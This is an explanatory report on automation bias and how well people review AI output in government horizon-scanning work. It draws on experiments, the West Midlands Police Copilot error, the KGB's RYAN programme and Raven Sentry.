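Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in behaviour. An important one for horizon scanning is whether people form their own view before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and forecasting experiments always answered first, and then tended to stick to their answers. Skitka's students had the aid's instructions in front of them as they worked, and followed about 65% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% and 18% in the aircraft experiments. The tasks differed in many other ways, so we can't be sure that the order explains the whole gap. But a reviewer in a scanning unit normally sees the flag first, like the students, so the low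 figures from West Point may understate how often reviewers follow wrong flags.

Expertise seems to make people harder to persuade. An analyst who has studied a country for ten years is less likely to accept a foolish claim about it, but also less likely to accept a correct claim that contradicts their earlier work. A newly assigned analyst has no strong first opinion to defend. In the 2022 survey, people who failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. Since diplomats change posts every few years, the same person might resist machine advice in one job and defer to it in the next.

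Nothing important depended on the answers in any of these experiments. The cadets were working for a tiny fraction of their course marks and the national security professionals for a better chance of winning an iPad. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Fear of blame may also affect officials' decisions. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. A reviewer who sends a minister a false coup warning may have to explain it later, but hardly anyone will find out if the reviewer drops a true one. That gives reviewers a reason to reject flags they half believe. Workload can push them toward either approving or dismissing flags, depending on which takes less effort.

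Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on its past accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. An analyst who checks flags about rare events will likewise see repeated mistakes, while the successes may take years to become apparent. Errors in a language model's summaries are much less visible because few people reread the original documents. The same analyst could therefore be too quick to dismiss a system's warnings about coups and too trusting of its summaries of embassy cables.

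## When does review become rubber-stamping?

An analyst who has found 200 machine-written summaries of embassy cables accurate has little reason to open the cables behind the next one. Skipping that one check may be sensible, but an analyst who skips every check is rubber-stamping, because they have no way to detect an error.

Nobody appears to have measured how often review becomes rubber-stamping in a scanning unit. The best evidence comes from studies of medical students, radiologists and paid online workers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on AI oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

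### Systems that are usually right

The more reliable a system is, the less a check is worth. Suppose an output is right with probability *p*, and a check would catch an error with probability *s*. Passing a wrong output wastes *L* hours of other people's work, and the check takes *c* hours. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × s × L > c

Suppose a wrong output wastes 20 hours, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes half an hour. If the system is right 90% of the time, a check saves 1.6 hours on average. If it is right 99% of the time, a check saves about ten minutes and isn't worth the half hour it takes, unless a mistake could do much more damage, such as causing a needless evacuation.

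Checking takes the reviewer's time, but other people usually bear the consequences of a missed error. Reviewers may therefore stop checking long before their ministry would want them to. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when checking is more worthwhile for them. An office can reasonably let very reliable outputs through unchecked, but it shouldn't record them as reviewed.

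Wrong advice from a system that has seemed reliable can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that early accuracy contributed to the later errors.

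In horizon scanning, flags about rare events are wrong too often to make reviewers complacent in this way. Complacency is more likely with the items a system discards, because so few of them are discarded by mistake. In the earlier example, only two of the 9,782 discarded items were real signals. Someone who spot-checked the discards would have to read thousands before finding a mistake, and would probably give up first.

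### Checks that cost more than approval

Verification complexity is how hard it is to check that an automated system has worked correctly. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although most specialists then believed it occurred only when people had several at once, as pilots do. These single tasks were typically diagnostic ones in which the machine's answer was hard to check. Working out what a flag means is a task of this kind.

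They suggested that the cause was cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. But few of the studies had tested whether people made significantly more errors with the machine than without it.

A later experiment supports the link with checking but casts doubt on the explanation. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed how 120 Australian medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients. In each case, one of the requested drugs was dangerous for the patient. The software correctly warned about it in some cases, missed it and warned about a safe drug in others, and was switched off in the rest. The students could open a drug reference on the same screen and knew it was more reliable than the software.

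Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software had missed it than when the software was off. Those who didn't look it up were more likely to prescribe it. Some students opened the right entry but still missed the danger, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". This happened to 46% with the software and 35% without it.

Overload doesn't seem to explain the errors, because students who missed the danger reported less cognitive load than students who noticed it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, also found that neither harder cases nor interruptions led to more automation bias errors. Students may have made less effort because they had the software. But missing the danger could also have lowered their cognitive load, because someone who hasn't noticed a problem has less to think about.

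Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 newer studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that people are less complacent about wrong advice when they put more effort into checking it. An office can't count on that effort if checking is laborious. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints helped when they made the right answer easy to verify, for instance by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. The hints failed when checking them took more effort than the person had spent on their own first answer. Officials are therefore more likely to properly check a flag that links to one paragraph than one that cites a 90-page report.

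### Bias in the Loop

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people approve more often when rejecting takes extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 paid online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel). Participants marked the figure correct or incorrect.

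The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone checked ten tables. The results cover only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. The experiment varied three things at random:

| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure also had to type in the right one | Fewer rejections, so people accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones |
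| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful effect |

Having to type a correction made people less likely to reject a figure, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them less accurate overall. They handled 68% of figures correctly with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

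A reviewer's reluctance to reject machine findings matters more when the machine is often wrong. If 95% of summaries are accurate, a reluctant reviewer mostly accepts accurate ones, but the same reluctance lets through many more errors when 92% of flags are false, as in the scanning example.

The first three suggestions had no effect, which suggests that a short run of good or bad results doesn't determine how people treat a system. This is weaker evidence about a tool that an office has used for three years. The bonus may have failed because it was too small, or because people were already doing their best.

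Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also tended to reject more correct figures.

This isn't a good reason to staff a review desk with people who dislike AI. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The task also favoured suspicion, since rejecting all seven figures would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the sceptics' advantage could shrink or reverse.

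Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without understanding the accounting rules.

#### Without an answer key

The pattern of errors may carry over to horizon scanning, but these percentages don't, because the right answer there is rarely on the screen. A reviewer will probably notice a wrong date more often than a weak inference from a genuine document. The reluctance to reject may also carry over if an office requires a written explanation to reject a flag but only a click to approve it.

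Participants also had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", but often nobody can tell yet whether a weak signal is right. Machine advice may make people less likely to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would make this worse.

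### Deadlines and caseloads

A deadline can encourage rubber-stamping because approving a finding is much faster than checking it. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews linked time pressure to automation bias, and Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. But the medical students had no time limit and still made many errors, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can either increase automation bias or reduce it. For example, an analyst with ten minutes left may drop a doubtful flag instead of approving it.

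Heavy caseloads can make proper review impossible. In the scanning example, a reviewer with 60 hours for 218 flags can spend half an hour on 120 of them and skip the other 98, or give all 218 about 16 minutes each.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality whenever there is persistently more material than reviewers can check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that approving every decision individually turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. Neither paper tests its claim with reviewers.

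*Flow-by-Flow* quotes two figures from academic publishing. About one in 20 papers accepted at two major computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented, and the reviewers had let them through. An estimated 21% of reviews submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, were entirely AI-generated. Submissions have grown quickly, but these figures don't show that overload caused the lapses.

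The prescribing experiment offers a small test, because some cases involved three drugs and others eight. Students spent 33.6% of their time in the drug reference on three-drug cases, but only 19.5% on eight-drug cases. The eight-drug cases took them about twice as long, so their total time in the reference hardly rose, although they had more than twice as many drugs to check. Yet they made no more automation bias errors. But eight drugs is a light load compared with hundreds of flags, and the students didn't have to keep it up for months.

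### Fluent prose

Language models write fluently and confidently, which may lead reviewers to trust their output more than it deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study in medicine that had tested it directly. A fair test would present reviewers with the same false claim in both polished and clumsy prose.

There is some indirect evidence. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Explanations, however, can make people accept more of the machine's answers, whether right or wrong.

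A chatbot's tone may also affect what people do when they are unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot and could use fact-checking tools. A warm conversational style nudged them to trust the chatbot when they were uncertain. Although 87% used at least one of the tools, many still relied on the chatbot, and some asked it to confirm its own answer, much as an analyst might ask a model whether its summary is accurate.

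### Several reviewers

When several people review an output, each may check it less carefully because they expect the others to catch any errors. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of wrong summaries, but after a second reviewer joins, each catches only 50%. If they make their mistakes independently, together they catch 75%, which is less than the first reviewer caught alone.

No published trial appears to have measured this effect among people reviewing AI output. There is better evidence for a related problem. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same machine suggestion. They cite research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. If three officials approve a flag after seeing the same suggestion, their agreement may therefore add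 little evidence that the flag is correct.

Shared responsibility can also leave the wrong person with the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is held responsible without having real control. A junior analyst who initials 200 flags a month could end up in this position. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It also points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach a reviewer.

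### What the organisation rewards

Kahn and colleagues, writing for CSET, sort the causes of automation bias into three levels. The first is the user, including what people know about a system and how much they trust it and themselves. The second is technical design, such as the interface and the feedback it gives. The third is the organisation, including its training, procedures and policies.

The analyst's assumptions, the screen's design and the unit's targets could all affect the same review. An analyst may wrongly assume that a tool reads Arabic as well as it reads English. The screen may show the "approve" button next to the summary but require four clicks to reach the source. The unit may judge its staff by how many flags they clear. Training the analyst would not change the screen or the target.

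Kahn and colleagues examine the organisational level by comparing two American air-defence systems with similar functions, both involved in fatal mistakes. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot system, and critics described the training as rote drills. For its AEGIS system, the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, and it warned in its manuals that parts of the system could fail. The comparison shows that organisations can build very different habits around similar machines, but two cases can't show how much any one policy changes the error rate.

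In *The Devil You Don't Know*, an experimental study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that people who considered themselves non-experts accepted more AI recommendations when the format kept changing. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see. An agency that often redesigns its review screen might therefore unintentionally make newer staff more deferential to the AI.

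The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence. The essay argues that digital platforms reward speed and legibility, which can gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it rarely causes an immediate error.

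An analyst in a scanning unit who spends a day finding out that the evidence behind a flag is too thin has nothing to put in the briefing. If managers notice only the analysts who quickly turn flags into clear paragraphs, others will learn to do the same instead of checking the evidence.

This is an experienced practitioner's argument, not a measurement. An agency could test part of it by comparing how often analysts report insufficient evidence before and after it introduces a faster platform. If those reports became less common, the agency would also have to check whether the evidence had improved.

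### Telling rubber-stamping from justified agreement

Two desks can each reject 20 of 1,000 machine-written summaries, a 2% rejection rate, and still differ greatly in how well they check them.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong summaries received | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong summaries rejected | 16 | 16 |
| Good summaries rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong summaries passed | 4 | 144 |

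Desk A catches 80% of the errors it receives and Desk B only 10%, but a manager who sees only the first row can't tell them apart. The rejection rate, *r*, combines three unknown quantities:

r = e × h + (1 − e) × a

Here *e* is the share of summaries that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong summaries that reviewers reject, and *a* is the share of correct summaries that they reject.

An office can estimate *h* by planting summaries that it knows to be wrong. If it planted 20 at each desk, Desk A would reject about 16 and Desk B about two. Those results would clearly separate the desks, but neither estimate would be precise. Desk A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The office also needs to include summaries that it knows to be good, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

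An office can test its reviewers by planting errors in summaries, even though nobody can yet mark a forecast about 2029 as right or wrong. It can change a date, invent a source or reverse a claim, so that a summary contradicts the document behind it. This tests whether reviewers check summaries against the evidence, but not how well they judge what the evidence means. The planted errors should vary in difficulty. If the errors in *Bias in the Loop* had all been typing errors, its participants would have looked much more reliable than they were.

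#### What they opened and how long they took

Logs of which sources reviewers opened are mainly useful for identifying reviewers who opened none. An analyst who approves a summary of 12 cables without opening any of them has probably not checked it, unless they had already read the cables. Opening a source is weaker evidence that a reviewer checked the finding properly, since almost half the medical students who looked up the drug behind a false warning still acted on the warning.

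Time spent on review is a similarly limited measure. Nobody can check 12 cables in 20 seconds, but a reviewer who took an hour may not have spent it checking. In the prescribing experiment, students who missed the danger spent 24.7% of their time in the drug reference, only slightly less than the 28.4% for those who caught it. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* took an average of 55 seconds per table whether they got it right or wrong, although people who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better after adjustment for other factors. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, found that how intensively people checked affected the quality of their decisions.

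Asking reviewers how much they rely on the machine is a poor substitute for these records. Hood's participants said they relied more on advice that came with fuller explanations, but their decisions showed no such difference. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. An official can doubt a summary, check its source and still rely on the summary.

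An office also needs to know whether a rejection changes anything. Even Desk A would achieve little if the summaries it rejected were already in the minister's briefing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical effect. It proposes examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate a case, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

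## What do documented cases show about checks that failed or worked?

Outsiders usually learn how officials checked a machine's output only when an inquiry takes evidence, an archive opens or someone who was there writes about it. Three such cases concern a British police force, the KGB and American intelligence officers in Afghanistan. In each, officials had to decide how far to trust a machine's output about a possible threat, though none of the cases took place in a horizon-scanning unit.

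### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, assessed the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. Its written report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the city council convenes to advise on safety at events, stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United in November 2023. No such match took place. One interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, according to Andy Cooke (2026) in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a preliminary letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary.

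Copilot may also have produced some of the force's main claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. MPs saw confidential evidence that those claims came from a Copilot query, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

A quick check of a fixture list could have exposed the invented match. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the report's material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Another commander wrote it, apparently with approval from the top of the force. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the force's leaders did not know about it at first. Leaders who did not know would have had no reason to be more suspicious of the sentence about West Ham than of the rest.

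Cooke's inspectors later compared the report with Dutch records and with what Dutch commanders told them:

| The force's report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
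| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke linked only the first of these errors to AI. The figure of 5,000 looks like a human mistake, because the Dutch commanders remembered giving it for a different match, in Paris. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, later called it a "professional assumption". So the force's checks let through errors from both people and software. Most of the errors made the visiting fans look more dangerous than they were, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment.

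#### Did the AI error cause the ban?

The invented match can't have caused the original decision. On 16 October, the advisory group recommended giving Maccabi's fans no tickets, after two spoken briefings that Cooke found broadly accurate. The report that mentioned West Ham came on 24 October, when the group was supposed to consider the matter afresh, and the ban stayed in place.

Other AI material could have influenced the police earlier. The committee found that a letter the police sent to the group on 10 October included questionable claims, some from an AI search. Cooke thinks the letter's errors would have been in commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. But the police also had real grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, says the report of 24 October underpinned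 the ban, which gives it more weight than Cooke's chronology does. Nobody has shown what the force would have recommended without Copilot.

Much of Cooke's criticism had nothing to do with AI. The force consulted local Jewish representatives too late. It asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, although other countries had hosted the club more recently. The officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away.

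The advisory group was a second possible check. Its chair asked first for a clearer rationale and later for a written report, and each request led to a document with new errors. The committee thought the group had failed to challenge the police and had let them "further harden their evidence". The police had already stated their preference, and asking people for reasons at that stage mostly encourages them to look for support. The group might have learned more by asking the police what evidence counted against a ban, or by reading the public Dutch reports itself.

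#### The denials to Parliament

MPs asked directly about AI and got the wrong answer twice. On 1 December Guildford told them that the match had come from "social media scraping". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that on 6 January he said the force did not use AI and an officer had "basically Googled" it. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the second hearing, but criticised his lack of curiosity.

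The MPs had asked someone who relied on a briefing from more junior staff. Cooke's inspectors carried out 20 interviews, and one interviewee told them that Copilot was the source. A minister who asks a department head whether an assessment used AI could also get a sincere but wrong answer, especially now that ordinary search engines include AI summaries, which staff may not think of as AI.

Guildford retired soon afterwards. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It is looking into an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

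Neither Cooke nor the committee published the Copilot search, so outsiders can't tell whether the user asked a leading question or whether the answer cited a source the user could have opened. Poor records may make such details hard to recover. Lynn Joyce (2026), the force's head of internal audit, named weak record keeping as a common cause of problems across many of the year's audits in her June 2026 *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*. None of those audits dealt specifically with the match.

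### The KGB's search for signs of war

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also looked for evidence of something its leaders already feared, a surprise attack by the United States and its allies. Its RYAN programme (a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack") was meant to warn of one.

One part was a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government declassified in 2015, describes a database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic power. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. KGB experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 desirable. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen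 to 45.

That number depended on people's choices about which items to include and how much weight to give each, though it looked like a measurement. The items reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War, which is a doubtful guide to nuclear war. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because most of them had trained as engineers.

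The other part was a search for signs of a coming attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, declared that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He had a special institute draw up collection requirements by November, although its staff asked for more time. Some field officers thought the requirements were badly designed because they had been rushed. Andropov also complained to Czechoslovakia's intelligence service that its response was disappointing, and the service's field offices soon received a top-priority order to collect the same kind of information.

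In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles lists some of the signs officers were to watch for: unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

#### How demand can produce reports

Most of these things also happen in peacetime. By 1986 the programme had settled on 292 indicators. If each looked abnormal for some innocent reason in 2% of weeks, an intelligence station watching them all would see about six abnormal signs in an ordinary week, and ten stations would report nearly 60. If headquarters became alarmed and demanded more reports, officers might become less strict about what counted as abnormal. If that raised the rate to 4%, the ten stations would send nearly 120 reports a week, although nothing had changed in Washington.

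Headquarters could make this worse by asking only for signs of war. Unless the stations also reported the 286 indicators that looked normal, an analyst in Moscow would struggle to tell a quiet week from a dangerous one. The advisory board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders prompted more reporting, which worried them further.

Intelligence professionals who could have broken the cycle doubted RYAN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later recalled that Soviet professionals did not take the system seriously. But private doubt does not work as a check, because an officer who reports a full car park still adds a sign of war to the file, even without believing that it means war.

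#### How much did RYAN matter?

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike and that their reliance on the computer model was a major reason. But it wrote that how far RYAN drove the Politburo's thinking "is not clear", and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

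Miles goes further, arguing from East German, Czechoslovak and other archives that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc leaders never thought the Able Archer exercise was cover for an attack. A month before the exercise began, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN were still to come. The claim that RYAN raised the alarm during Able Archer rests mainly on Gordievsky's recollections.

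Miles has the better evidence on that point, but the evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, most of the newer East German and KGB files on RYAN cover the period from 1984 and don't discuss Able Archer. The lack of any mention of the exercise therefore proves little. Soviet leaders could also have been frightened without RYAN. The National Security Archive, an American research group that obtained many of the documents, thinks the Soviet alarm was both real fear and propaganda.

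There is little evidence that a computer nearly started a nuclear war, but the records do show leaders demanding signs of an attack, setting rushed deadlines and pressing an ally that seemed unenthusiastic. This shows how such a cycle could start, but not how far it affected decisions.

Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. The advisory board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. If Miles is right, the danger they avoided was smaller than the board believed. More than 40 years later, historians still disagree about how to read warning signs that both sides had to judge within days.

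### Raven Sentry's 70%

Of the three cases, Raven Sentry comes closest to a success. American intelligence officers in Kabul developed it to warn of insurgent attacks when the United States was withdrawing troops and had fewer people to watch the country. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff there, describes it in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. The tool combined the history of attacks with open sources such as news reports, weather data and commercial satellite images, and warned when a provincial or district centre seemed to be at risk.

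The analysts who received the warnings also reviewed them. They used the warnings to decide where to look more closely with other intelligence. A false warning could therefore waste some of their time without leading directly to a military operation, and the other intelligence gave them a chance to find the tool's mistake.

They also learned quickly whether a warning was right, because an attack either came or did not. This let them measure accuracy, which horizon scanners can seldom do, and Spahr reports that it was about 70% by October 2020.

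The figure is still hard to interpret. If it means that attacks followed 70 of every 100 warnings, it is a positive predictive value and, like Discovery's hit rate, does not count the events the tool missed.

How impressive 70% is also depends on how often attacks happened, and fighting was widespread in Afghanistan in 2020. If insurgents attacked a district in half of all two-week periods, someone who predicted an attack in every period would be right 50% of the time, and 70% would be a modest improvement. If they attacked in only 5% of periods, 70% would be remarkable.

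People's responses to the warnings could also have distorted the score. If Afghan forces reinforced a town after a warning and the insurgents stayed away, a correct warning would count as false. If analysts watched the listed places more closely, they might notice small attacks there that they would have missed elsewhere, which would make the tool look more accurate than it was.

Above all, the 70% figure measures how well the tool performed, not how well people checked it. A longer trial might have shown how well analysts told right warnings from wrong ones, but the tool's use ended when the coalition left Afghanistan in August 2021. Spahr also took part in the work he describes, so he knows things an outsider would not, but his account cannot replace an independent evaluation.

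### Why failures fill the public record

In all three cases, much depended on whether people looked for evidence that could have contradicted the machine. The analysts in Kabul had other intelligence they could consult. West Midlands Police had fixture lists and official Dutch reports, but still passed on claims that those records contradicted. The KGB mainly asked for more of the same kinds of indicators, which could more easily increase its alarm than reduce it.

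For any of these cases, nobody has published a full count of what the system produced, how much was wrong and what the reviewers did with it. We don't know, for example, how many other Copilot searches West Midlands staff made, or how many wrong answers they noticed and discarded.

Without such counts, published cases are misleading, because errors that reviewers catch rarely become public. If somebody in Birmingham had looked up the West Ham match and deleted the sentence, Parliament would have had no error to ask about. Suppose reviewers across a government receive 1,000 wrong outputs in a year and catch 900 of them. Five of the 100 they miss cause a scandal, and an article describes one of the 900 they catch. A reader who found all six accounts would think that checks fail five times out of six, when they fail one time in ten.

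Scandals also attract simpler explanations than the evidence supports. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, concludes that the malfunction "directly led to harm". The entry does not represent the OECD's official views, and Cooke's chronology doesn't support its conclusion. Jacques (2026) made a different mistake in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, published in the trade magazine Police Professional, by reporting that Cooke had found that the chief constable himself used AI to compile false intelligence. Cooke's letter contains no such finding. Anyone who collects cases from databases and news reports will collect such mistakes too.

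Secrecy and self-interest can bias the record in the opposite direction. An intelligence agency can classify its failures, and people who built a tool are more likely to write about one that worked. Miles points out that so few cases about sensitive nuclear questions are public that reinterpreting one can change the overall picture. Cases can therefore show how a check breaks down, but not how often it does.

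An office could partly correct this bias by recording the errors its reviewers catch as well as those they miss. Each entry would need only the machine's claim, the evidence that contradicted it and the stage at which someone noticed the error. After a year, the office would know which checks had caught errors, but not how many errors had got past them.

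## Which review procedures catch more errors?

Experiments are better than logs of caught errors for comparing review procedures, because the researchers know in advance which of the machine's answers are wrong and can tell which errors each procedure misses. But most of these experiments tested members of the public, and the intelligence analysts in the trials below judged photographs or worked through exercises instead of reviewing real flags.

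This table ranks the main procedures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce errors. The order is a judgement, and a procedure near the bottom may still work.

| Rank | Procedure | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the machine decide when it is confident, and people decide the rest | A large experiment with members of the public | Needs confidence scores that someone has tested |
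| 2 | Combine separate judgements from several reviewers | A clear gain in an exercise with analysts | Takes more staff, and fails if reviewers copy each other |
| 3 | Give links and explanations that make checking quick | Several experiments, but most explanations add little | Can make wrong answers more convincing |
| 4 | Make reviewers judge first or reflect | Mixed, with several null results | Slower, and people may reject more right advice |
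| 5 | Plant test items | Laboratory experiments on visual search | Invented items could leak into real reporting |
| 6 | Give a short training course | One small trial with analysts | No untrained group for comparison |
| 7 | Use analysis of competing hypotheses | No gain in accuracy among analysts | Takes time |
| Not ranked | Sample unflagged material | Measures omission errors, so the case for it is statistical | Needs a lot of reading |

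### People and AI together

Adding a person to a system does not always improve its results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But where researchers also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

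Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a hypothesis for future experiments to test, because the studies that divided the work also differed in other ways. The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did better than people alone when people were stronger at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research should test how people learn to work with AI, since they can't adapt if the set-up gives them no chance to learn.

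*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. It also found that doctors using a model did not always do better than the model alone.

A scanning unit rarely knows whether its software or its analysts would do better alone. Until it tests both, it can't tell whether a reviewer who overrules the software is correcting an error or introducing one.

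### Dividing cases by the machine's confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a way to divide work between people and AI. They asked people recruited online in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% were. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o (a 2024 model), had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. The results here are from the paper's January 2026 version.

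The researchers used the known answers to adjust the AI's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Then 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

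This leads to a simple rule. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people get right after seeing *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false", so it should decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

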